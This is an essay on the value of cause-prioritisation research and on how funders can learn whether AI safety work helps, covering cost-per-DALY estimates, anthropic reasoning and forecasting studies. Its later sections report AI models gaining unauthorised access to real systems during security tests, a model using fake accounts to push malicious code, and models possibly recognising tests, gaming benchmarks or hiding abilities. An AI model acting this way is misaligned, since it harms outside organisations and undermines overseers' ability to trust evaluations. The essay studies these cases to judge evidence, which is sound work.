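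After a small allowance for recommending the wrong change, the expected gain is about 1,000 DALYs, so the research costs about $115 per DALY. Rethink Priorities estimates that the charities GiveWell recommends cost $50 to $100 per DALY. Rethink Priorities' published figure of $89 for the research falls inside that range, and the corrected figure of $115 falls just outside it. To match a charity at $100 per DALY, the report would need a 31% chance of changing the grant, and to match one at $50 it would need a 62% chance. In the second example, where a funder moves from $1,000 to $100 per DALY, the research costs about $51 per DALY.

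The next table gives the cost of the research per DALY averted, using the corrected cost and keeping the target at $250 per DALY.

| What the funder pays per DALY now | Half a year of credit | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $229 | $115 | $57 | $23 |
| $1,000 | $302 | $151 | $75 | $30 |
| $500 | $452 | $226 | $113 | $45 |
| $300 | $1,357 | $679 | $339 | $136 |

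The funder's starting point has little effect on the value of further research unless it is already close to the target. A funder that pays $1,000 per DALY averted is twenty times as cost-effective as one that pays $20,000, but its $1 million still averts only 1,000 of a possible 4,000 DALYs.

The years of credit matter in every row, and Rethink Priorities thinks they could range from less than half a year to more than five years. A few unusual projects may account for most of the average. If four out of five changes would have happened a year later anyway, and the fifth would have happened 15 years later, the average is 3.8 years, and nearly 80% of it comes from the fifth change. This favours research on questions that nobody else is likely to ask.

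In the same example, the cost per DALY falls from $115 to about $66 if the researchers already work with the funder, because they save the cost of finding it. It falls from $115 to about $11 if the funder spends $10 million instead of $1 million, because a report costs much the same for either budget.

### Weak funders and strong ones

Rethink Priorities also found that it can be better to move an ineffective funder to a middling option than to improve an already effective funder's giving. In its animal-welfare figures, one funder goes from $20 per DALY averted to $10, and another with the same budget goes from $6 to $5. The first funder ends up less effective than the second was at the start, but its change averts an additional 50,000 DALYs per $1 million, compared with 33,000 for the second. The research costs $1.64 per additional DALY averted for the first funder and $2.46 for the second.

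This is a good reason for researchers not to work only with the most careful funders, but only if the strong funder has little room to improve. If a report could move the strong funder from $6 to $3, the gain would be 167,000 DALYs. The weak funder also has to be at least two-thirds as likely to act on the report, and it may be spending badly because something stops it from changing, such as a legal restriction or a commitment to one theme.

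The model leaves out the cost of changing course, which can include exit grants to old grantees and new staff for the new programme. It also covers only research that estimates the cost-effectiveness of interventions. If half of an organisation's projects were of another kind and had no value, the true cost of each useful report would double.

### What a foundational institute would have to achieve

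A philosophy paper usually has to persuade the people who write reports for funders before it can affect a grant. This extra step lowers its chance of changing anything, but a general finding can affect far more money than a report for one funder.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford was the main academic centre for foundational work until it closed in 2025. It had about 16 full-time researchers near the end. At Rethink Priorities' cost of $181,000 per researcher per year, seven years at that size would cost about $20 million. If GPI's work made Open Philanthropy's grants of about $750 million a year 1% more effective three years sooner than would otherwise have happened, the gain would be worth about $22 million, enough to cover the cost. If there was only a one in twenty chance that the work improved the grants at all, the improvement would have to be about 18% for the expected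 gain to cover the cost.

An improvement of that size is possible if causes differ as much as they seem to. But nobody has measured how much GPI changed anyone's grants.

80,000 Hours' *Why I’ve come to think global priorities research is more important* (2020) argues that this research multiplies the value of everything else the effective altruism community does, so its value grows as the community grows. A footnote weakens the argument by pointing out that a discovery made today only brings forward discoveries that would have come later. If the community would have reached a finding in three years anyway, reaching it now multiplies the value of only three years of its work.

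### The case that the field is too small

In about 2014, Katja Grace's *Cause prioritization research* gave a simple calculation in favour of spending more on such research. Suppose $5 million of research improves 0.1% of the world's philanthropic spending by 5% for ten years. With over $300 billion of giving a year, the improvement is worth $150 million of extra philanthropy, 30 times what the research cost.

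The calculation measures the gain in average philanthropic dollars, but the $5 million could go to a charity that is better than average. 80,000 Hours estimates that health spending in poor countries can save about 100 times as many lives as health spending in rich ones. If the best existing charity is more than 30 times as good as the average, giving it the $5 million does more good than Grace's research would. Large differences between causes make comparing them worthwhile, but they also raise the value of what the money could do instead.

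80,000 Hours estimates that $5 million to $10 million a year goes to global priorities research, while governments, foundations and individuals spend more than $500 billion a year trying to improve the world. It guesses that better priorities could raise world output by more than 10%, and that doubling the research budget would achieve about 1% of that benefit. With world output at $75 trillion, this implies a gain of $75 billion a year, or at least $7,500 for each extra dollar. These guesses are so loose that the result, like any extreme estimate, needs a severe discount. A 99.9% discount would leave $7.50 of world output per dollar, which is a smaller benefit than GiveWell's ordinary grants provide.

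*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, written in 2020 by a former organiser of the effective altruism community in London, looks at what the field was actually producing. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* gives it marks out of ten for five kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Mark |
|---|---|
| Practical research on improving the long-term future | 6 |
| Broad investigations and comparisons of causes | 5 |
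| How to set priorities for political power or media influence instead of money | 2 |
| Evidence on economic growth, policy change and other things that are hard to test in trials | 1 |
| Priorities under different moral views | 0 |

The total is 14 out of 50. The marks are one person's judgement, and the author talked to few of the organisations involved, but the explanation for the gaps is convincing. An organisation that compares causes tends to find one it likes and specialise in it. Few donors will pay for research that might point away from their favourite cause, and Rethink Priorities said it had ended up working mostly on animal welfare because the funding was there. A new group also has to win an audience for its findings. Rethink Priorities' example includes this cost too, with about 40% of the project's budget going to finding the funder.

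A GPI researcher replied in the comments that some of this research existed in a form people didn't recognise. In the researcher's experience, people who start listing causes and adding up the consequences of each soon find that the consequences interact too much for the list to help. Economists who study climate policy handle this with a simplified model of the whole world, in which they can change a carbon cap or a subsidy and see what follows. Two papers that treated philanthropy similarly were nearly ready at the time, one on whether to give now or later and one on economic growth and existential risk.

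The 2025 staff count described in the previous section supports the complaint that few people compare causes, since nearly nine-tenths of the staff compared options within a single cause. That could still be the right division of labour if the best interventions in every cause were about equally good, because comparing causes would then gain little. But if the best intervention in one cause is ten times as good as the best in another, choosing carefully within the worse cause cannot make up the difference. Finding out which is true would require more comparison across causes than anyone has yet done.

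### Reasons to expect less

Funders may ignore the research. Rethink Priorities guesses that a funder has a 30% chance of acting on a recommendation, but it assumes 95% to 99% for the animal welfare funders it already works with. Writing only for funders who ask for evidence would make the research more likely to be used, but those funders would probably have found the answer elsewhere before long, so the researchers can claim credit for fewer years of better decisions. The funders whose decisions would not improve without outside help are often the least likely to listen.

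Researchers may also have made the easiest discoveries already. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* argues that after nearly a decade, malaria nets and AI research were still at the top of everyone's list. 80,000 Hours conceded in the same year that the field had recently produced no paradigm-shifting arguments. This could mean that too few people were looking, or that there was little left to find. In applied research, the work on lead exposure suggests that too few people were looking, since it began late and still led to a large new fund. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in foundational research.

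Even a real gain in knowledge may not change what donors should do. *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022) admits that it was a mistake to overlook the case for research into neglected parts of existential risk. Others paid for that research, and by 2022 donors had a much clearer idea of what they could usefully fund, including several biosecurity projects. The author still didn't think donors in general should switch from global poverty to existential risk.

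Some philosophical questions may never yield an answer that a funder can use. GPI's publications include a defence of strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions, and a paper that challenges the enormous value longtermists place on reducing existential risk. A good philosophy department should publish opposing views, and doing so can save funders from acting on a bad argument, but funders still have to choose between the papers. Some of the results also depend on quantities that nobody has measured. When a reader raised this problem in 2020, the GPI researcher agreed that empirical work would help but didn't expect the institute's new economists to do it soon.

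An older 80,000 Hours profile, also called *Global priorities research*, argues that the research is worth attempting even if it fails, because ruling the field out would be highly useful. But it also says an important weakness is that researchers often can't tell whether they are making progress. If so, they will struggle to recognise failure, and a failed attempt will not rule out much.

Finally, nearly everyone who has assessed the value of this research has a stake in it. Rethink Priorities assessed its own work. The older profile says that 80,000 Hours' parent charity did such research and would probably be biased towards continuing to believe in it. When 80,000 Hours recommended donations to GPI in 2020, two of its trustees worked there. Grace interviewed eight people, many from the same social movement as herself, and warned readers not to take much from their agreement. She also noted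 that if this research were as good as its supporters think, one might expect more people to have paid for it. None of this makes the arguments wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to evidence that the research has changed decisions.

### What the research has changed

80,000 Hours and Grace both list decisions that the field may have influenced. The next table gives the largest sums, and one smaller claim.

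| Who did the research | Decision | Sum | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen Consensus Center, which asks leading economists to rank interventions | British spending on nutrition | $4 billion | The government cited the research |
| Global Priorities Project, a small group in Oxford | British funding for research on the diseases that cause the most suffering | £2.5 billion | The group argued for the change, as one small influence among many |
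| Copenhagen Consensus Center | The US President's Malaria Initiative | $1.2 billion | 80,000 Hours says that the research helped to persuade the government |
| Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures' grants in 2015 | $76.7 million | The foundation took its advice |
| GiveWell | Individual donations in 2015 | $39.7 million | Donors gave to the charities it recommended |
| Pew-MacArthur Results First Initiative | Programmes in six US states | $38 million | The initiative's own claim |

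The billions in government spending linked to the Copenhagen Consensus Center are the weakest evidence, because a government may cite a study to support a decision it has already made. Grace says it is hard to know how much the centre changed the decisions that cite it. Still, the centre spent only $1 million to $2 million a year. If its work raised the chance of the $1.2 billion malaria programme going ahead by one percentage point, it moved $12 million in expectation.

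GiveWell has the clearest record of research directing donations to more effective charities. 80,000 Hours notes that only about 4% of American donations go to international causes, so most of the $15.5 million that GiveWell's readers gave to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2015 would probably have gone to charities in the United States. 80,000 Hours estimates that the money will save around 2,000 lives. However, most of GiveWell's work compares interventions within global health, so this is better evidence for the value of applied research within a cause than for the value of comparing causes.

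Open Philanthropy spent about $2.5 million comparing causes in 2015. To justify that cost, the research had to make the year's $76.7 million of grants about 3% more effective. It probably did, given how much causes differ in effectiveness, but nobody knows what Good Ventures would otherwise have funded. The work on lead exposure is a better test because total spending on the problem rose more than fourfold. But some of that money might have come anyway, and some would have done good elsewhere.

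The effects of foundational research on what people think about are easier to see than its effects on what they fund. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a careers guide from April 2026, credits foundational researchers with starting the study of wild animal welfare and with first asking whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, a question now on the agenda at the AI company Anthropic. It also describes how Toby Ord, after writing a book on existential risk, advised the office of the UN Secretary-General and contributed to a major UN report. The report's proposals resembled many of his ideas, but it is hard to say how many of the proposals would have been included without him.

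In 2020, 80,000 Hours thought that Philip Trammell's foundational work on the timing of donations might soon significantly change how the community used its resources. It had become more sympathetic to patient longtermism, which favours saving resources for later, partly because of his arguments and partly because it had come to doubt that very powerful AI would arrive soon. By 2025, it was narrowing its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and thought that most of the best careers involved helping the transition to AGI go well (80,000 Hours, 2025). Trammell's argument could be sound and still matter much less to an organisation that now expected powerful AI sooner.

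### Who does the work in 2026

Both of Oxford's main centres for foundational research have closed. The Future of Humanity Institute, which did much of the early work on existential risk, shut in 2024. In its announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, including a freeze on fundraising and hiring from 2020.

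The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Its closing notice gives no reason, but lists five books, well over a hundred papers, 20 academic workshops and a training programme that sent young economists to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. GPI put so much effort into academia because many of effective altruism's ideas were not yet mainstream among academics, which it blamed on a lack of rigorous foundational research (Global Priorities Institute, 2019). Some of its former students and visitors may go on to do that research at other universities, so part of GPI's value may be still to come.

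The closures are weak evidence about whether the research was worth funding, since one followed a dispute with a university and the other has no public explanation. They do leave a large gap, because GPI accounted for about 16 of the roughly 20 full-time posts devoted to comparing causes in the 2025 staff count. Unless its researchers have continued elsewhere, fewer than four of these posts remain. About four more people compared individual interventions across causes, nearly all at Rethink Priorities.

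Applied research is doing better. 80,000 Hours' *Research into global priorities* names Coefficient Giving as the leading organisation. Coefficient Giving uses its findings directly in its own grantmaking, so its researchers don't have to persuade an outside funder. GiveWell continues to work on global health, and Rethink Priorities still has a Worldview Investigations Team whose work is close to traditional global priorities research.

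80,000 Hours now marks that guide as out of date and sends readers to the one on macrostrategy, its name for big-picture research on humanity's future. The clearest example of an organisation doing this work is Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very rapid progress in AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. They cover foundational questions, such as what a good future would be like, as well as applied ones, such as which risks from AI people have neglected. (Whether some of this could wait for better AI tools is a separate question.)

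Most of these researchers start from the view that AI matters most. They are well placed to compare one risk from AI with another, but less well placed to judge whether a donor should give to AI safety or to malaria prevention. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a footnote that macrostrategy researchers might also ask whether its focus on AI is right. A donor who wants an independent answer can commission applied work from Rethink Priorities, but to fund foundational work, they would now have to support individual academics or help start a new centre.

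## Learning what works when the catastrophe has never happened

Donors who pay for mosquito nets can check later whether fewer children died. With work against an existential catastrophe, they can only check whether the catastrophe has happened yet, which gives them almost no evidence about whether the work helped.

Suppose the annual risk is 0.2%, and an intervention either halves it to 0.1% or does nothing. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the quiet years favour "it worked" over "it did nothing" by a ratio of

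$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.998}\right)^{10} \approx 1.01$$

A donor who started at 50% should move to 50.25%. It would take about 700 years without a catastrophe for the ratio to reach 2, and about 3,000 for it to reach 20. A controlled trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test would have to follow about 2,300 worlds with the intervention and 2,300 without it for ten years.

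Quiet years are more informative when the risk is high. If an intervention might have cut an annual risk from 10% to 5%, ten quiet years are 1.7 times as likely if it worked as if it didn't. They are also 2.8 times as likely under an annual risk of 0.2% as under one of 10%. So a clean record can count against an alarming forecast without showing which intervention helped, if any did. These figures assume a constant risk, and ten quiet years with weak AI systems are poor evidence about stronger ones.

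### The anthropic shadow

The record may also be misleading, because people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that could cause human extinction occur.

In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life survives only 10% of eruptions. Half of all periods pass without an eruption, 5% have an eruption that life survives, and 45% have one that ends it. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about one in 11 of their past periods (0.05 / 0.55), although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

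Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply the rate they observe by 5.5. Their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and this evidence cancels the correction. Suppose survivors find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the true rate is one in two or one in 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
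|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The low rate, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | The high rate, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The low rate, by 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument uses only the second row. Someone who uses all the evidence should believe the observed rate, just as they would after 11 coin flips.

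People who believe in the shadow often compare survivors to someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, who learns nothing about small fish by catching only large ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has large holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. He thinks survival is likewise evidence that eruptions are rare, because people are more likely to survive if they are.

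The same dispute affects estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be a million times more likely if the annual risk were one in 100 million than if it were about one in 14,000. They worried that this survival would not be evidence for the lower risk if a species needs 200,000 years to produce anyone able to study its past. Thomas answers that they treated humanity's survival to that point as background knowledge, when it is part of the evidence. Counting it restores the factor of a million.

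Thomas expects resistance to another step in his argument. Suppose someone doesn't yet know which person they are, and thinks the world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100. If they then learned who they were, they would favour the smaller world by ten to one, since each person makes up a larger share of it. Catastrophes change how many people ever live, so this reasoning could change the estimated risk. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on such puzzles. That seems right, since otherwise the odds of a coin flip would depend on how many people are born as a result.

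If the anthropic shadow is real, a clean record gives little reassurance about events that would kill everyone. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) goes further and argues that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that unexpectedly small human actions could trigger it. If Thomas is right, a long clean record is strong evidence of safety. The dispute hardly matters yet for AI, because its record is so short that it is very weak evidence even if Thomas is right.

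### What funders can measure instead

Funders therefore have to judge their work by an observable proxy. How useful that proxy is depends on how closely it is linked to the catastrophe.

Anyone who counts near misses assumes that the same events would have ended in disaster with slightly worse luck. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, then checked about 481 million transcripts chosen more widely and found nothing else as serious.

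The count rose by a third because Anthropic looked harder, not because the models had become more dangerous. The rate is even less clear, because it depends on which transcripts are counted. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, and among those the rate is one in 2.3 million. A funder that judged a safety programme by the number of reported near misses would penalise it for improving the reporting.

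We can learn about large disasters from smaller ones if the same process produces both. The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The plant's owner raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. The tsunami that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

Fitting a curve to past disasters doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the death tolls of pandemics that kill at least a million people follow a power law. With a tail exponent of 0.5, about one such pandemic in 90 would be large enough to kill all 8 billion people. With an exponent of 1, it would be one in 8,000, and with 1.5, about one in 700,000. The record of smaller pandemics is too short to determine the exponent precisely, and the power law may not hold for pandemics that large.

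A funder can also look for intermediate outcomes in its theory of change, the chain of steps by which a grant is supposed to do good. This assumes that the later steps will follow. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs on patients whose heartbeats the drugs had already steadied. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs had achieved the intermediate outcome but more than doubled the death rate. An AI safety grant could fail in the same way if it trained researchers who went on to make AI more powerful rather than safer.

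Comparing AI with another dangerous technology assumes that the two technologies' safeguards fail for similar reasons and at similar rates. Even predictions within one technology can be badly wrong. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years, and at least five cores had melted, or about one every 2,900 years of operation. Three of the five melted at Fukushima because of the same tsunami, and counting them as one failure changes the rate to about one every 4,800 years. Someone using nuclear power to estimate the risk from AI would have to choose among these figures before asking whether the two technologies are alike. Reactors run for decades with much the same design, which gives regulators time to learn from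 accidents, whereas companies replace their leading AI models within months.

Expert forecasts can combine all of this evidence, but relying on them means assuming that skill at answering questions with known answers carries over to one that nobody can check. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Forecasters with excellent records on other topics put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

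The tournament also asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the other forecasters 2.3%. That favours the specialists by 3.7 to 1 on how fast AI would progress. But people can agree about the speed of progress and still disagree about whether very capable AI would kill everyone, so it says much less about which extinction forecast to trust. (Other researchers have asked forecasters which earlier signs would most change their minds.)

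Laboratory tests of AI behaviour rely on the assumption that a model will act the same way when the stakes are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

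Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested. If they could tell, their better scores are weak evidence that they are safer. Cotra (2026) raises a similar doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* about the benchmarks that companies publish, since training may have taught models to game them. The samples are also small, so even a model that behaved perfectly in all 43 runs could still misbehave about 7% of the time.

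### How a weak link shrinks the update

Suppose a funder is considering a grant to develop a new safety training method. The grant will do 30 units of good per dollar if the method reduces the risk of catastrophe, and none otherwise. The funder thinks there is a 20% chance the method works, so the grant has an expected value of 6 units per dollar, less than the 10 units the funder could get elsewhere.

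Researchers then test a model trained with the method. If the test reflects how the model would behave when it mattered, the model has a 90% chance of passing if the method works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the test doesn't reflect this, perhaps because the model recognises tests, it has a 90% chance of passing either way. Let L be the probability that the test reflects real behaviour. After a pass, the chance that the method works is

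$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times (0.9 - 0.7L)}$$

| L | Worth of the grant after a pass | Worth after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 3.8 |

With a perfect link, a pass more than doubles the grant's estimated worth, and the funder should make the grant. With a 50% link, a pass raises the estimate by less than half, and the funder should still spend the money elsewhere. The test can change this decision only if L is above about 64%. Below that, even a carefully run test has no value to this funder.

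Failing a test considerably lowers the estimated chance that a method works, even when the link is weak, because a method that works would rarely fail. This makes such tests better for rejecting methods than for approving them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* on its own models (August 2026) argues that they are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, tests of the current ones and safeguards that might limit the damage. It also lists ways this conclusion could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or may be hiding some of their abilities.

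METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

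That last doubt matters most for anyone trying to learn from the report. Suppose the methods would lead to a finding of low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was high should lower that only to 7.6% after seeing such a finding. Evidence that the models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe is stronger, but it applies only until the models improve.

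Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access in November, when it examined a separate danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

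Quiet periods can also count as evidence in these reviews. When METR (2026) assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, several weeks of public use without a major incident raised METR's confidence. How much a quiet period should raise confidence depends on how a dangerous model would behave. A model with a 50% chance of causing a visible incident each week would get through six weeks without one less than 2% of the time, but a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would nearly always get through them without one.

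Researchers can test some of METR's doubts by deliberately training a model to have a hidden fault, then seeing whether a separate team finds it using the company's usual methods. If the team misses the fault in seven models out of ten, a clean result from those methods means little. This test still assumes that planted faults are about as hard to find as accidental ones.

### Looking back at past grants

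Few people have tried to find out what AI safety grants achieved. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) investigated early grants from a fund that supports work on existential risk, much of it on AI. Sempere used public information and didn't contact the people involved, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much he could learn that way. This method can show whether a grantee published the promised paper, but not reliably whether anybody used it or whether the grantee would have written it without the money.

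The fund has since grown. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. At $1,000 each, evaluating all of these grants would cost about 2.7% of the money. That would be worthwhile if it made a similar sum of later grants 2.7% more effective. However, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, so an outsider would miss about one in six. If those grants were unusually sensitive, the rest may not be typical.

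An evaluator with access to the fund's records could do better by comparing people it narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected. The fund accepted half of the applications it didn't reject immediately, so there should be plenty of both. If 60% of the funded group and 40% of the rejected group were working on AI safety two years later, about 95 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This would measure the grants' effect on careers, but not the effect of those careers on the risk of catastrophe.

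Evaluations can identify failures more easily than successes. In July 2022, EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, approved $100,000 for a video game explaining why an advanced AI may be hard to switch off. Almost two years later, a search found no mention of the game online. If the game never reached the public, it can't have changed anyone's mind, and the funder can conclude that this part of the plan failed without a theory about AI catastrophe.

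### Can anyone prioritise work without feedback?

Critics say that nobody can sensibly rank projects whose results they will never see, because mistakes go uncorrected and money goes to whoever tells the most convincing story. The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse is to shrink each estimate according to its likely error, but without feedback nobody knows how large the errors are. The heart drugs show that even the sign of an estimate can be wrong. These critics conclude that donors should prefer causes where they can find out whether they are helping.

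The opposing answer is that donors have to divide their money somehow and can make some comparisons without seeing the final outcome. Suppose two grants of the same size would each try to persuade a leading AI company to adopt the same safety method. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 5% chance. Nobody knows how much good the method would do, but as long as it does some, the first grant's expected benefit is ten times the second's.

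This works because both grants depend on the same unknown step. If one grant supports a training method and the other supports a new law, the unknown steps differ and no longer cancel out. Comparing either grant with mosquito nets is harder still, because the donor needs an actual estimate of how much the grant reduces the risk. Likewise, in a bandit model with unseen payoffs, the funder can learn only if its observations have a known connection to the payoff.

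The critics are therefore right about many comparisons between different kinds of AI safety work and most comparisons with other causes, where a donor's ranking depends heavily on judgement, but they are wrong about choices between grants that share the same path to impact. A funder that supports many such grants has good reason to pay for research on the step they share, such as whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere, because one finding could change the estimated value of all of them.

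## Finding the questions about AI risk most worth answering

A funder could pay researchers to study hundreds of questions about AI risk, such as whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has looked for the most informative questions by asking people how much each answer would change their estimate of the risk. This is a good way to find out why people disagree, but a less reliable way to choose research, because an answer can change someone's estimate of the risk without changing what they should fund.

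### Asking people what would change their minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) started from interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events in other fields. Each interviewee built a conditional tree, a diagram that links nearer events to a distant outcome and shows, for each event, how probable the outcome would be if that event happened. The outcome here was human extinction caused by AI before 2100.

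An interview took about an hour and went roughly like this:

1. The interviewer explains the tree and offers $1,000 if the interview leads to one of the study's best questions.
2. The interviewee estimates the risk of extinction from AI and names the main forces behind it.
3. The interviewee suggests events that could happen by 2030, are at least 10% likely, and would raise the estimate a lot.
4. The interviewee picks the best event, or combines several, and describes it in more detail.
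5. The interviewee estimates the risk again, supposing that the event has happened.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070.

The interviewers later thought they should also have asked how likely each event was. They noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than less dramatic but more likely ones.

Other members of the team turned the suggestions into 75 questions. One expert, for example, worried that AI could take away many people's control over their own lives. The events that count in the team's question about this include AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year.

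Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. They then more fully rated 13 of those questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, spending about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated a few questions each.

### Measuring how much an answer tells you

McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but it measures a change in belief, not an improvement in a decision. Suppose someone thinks the risk is p, and that learning the answer to a question would move this to q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of the move:

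$$D(q \,\|\, p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The study averages this over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. It then divides by the entropy of the original belief, which is the average move that would result from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen:

$$\text{share of maximum} = \frac{P(c)\,D(q_c \| p) + P(\text{not } c)\,D(q_{\text{not }c} \| p)}{-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)}$$

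Here c is the event in question. The denominator is a ceiling, as the expected value of perfect information is for decisions.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 1%, and an indicator with a 10% chance of occurring would raise it to 5%. If the indicator doesn't occur, the risk must fall to about 0.56%, so that the probability-weighted average remains 1%. The divergence is 0.0413 if the indicator occurs and 0.0012 if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 0.0052. The entropy of a 1% belief is 0.0560, so the indicator provides about 9% of the maximum possible information.

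The score rises steeply with the size of the possible change. An indicator that would raise the risk only from 1% to 2% scores 0.8%. One that has a 1% chance of occurring and would raise the risk to 50% scores about 31%, although 99 times out of 100 the person would learn very little. The measure therefore gives higher scores to the dramatic events that the interviewees tended to suggest.

### What the ratings showed

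Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters found the new ones nine times as informative, on average, as the platform ones (p = .025). But both averages were low, at about 1.2% of the maximum for the new questions and a little over 0.1% for the platform questions. Among questions that resolve later, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant. The table lists the superforecasters' top five questions and four others.

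| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
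| Experts expect pathogens that could cause extinction to become feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (platform question) | 2027 | 0.3% | Not asked |
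| AI matches human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The superforecasters seemed to care most about concrete harms, and the experts about alignment with developers' aims. The same event could also move the two groups' risk estimates in opposite directions. If no capable and aligned system existed by 2070, the experts would raise their estimate by about half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. The superforecasters would perhaps infer that nobody had built a very capable AI.

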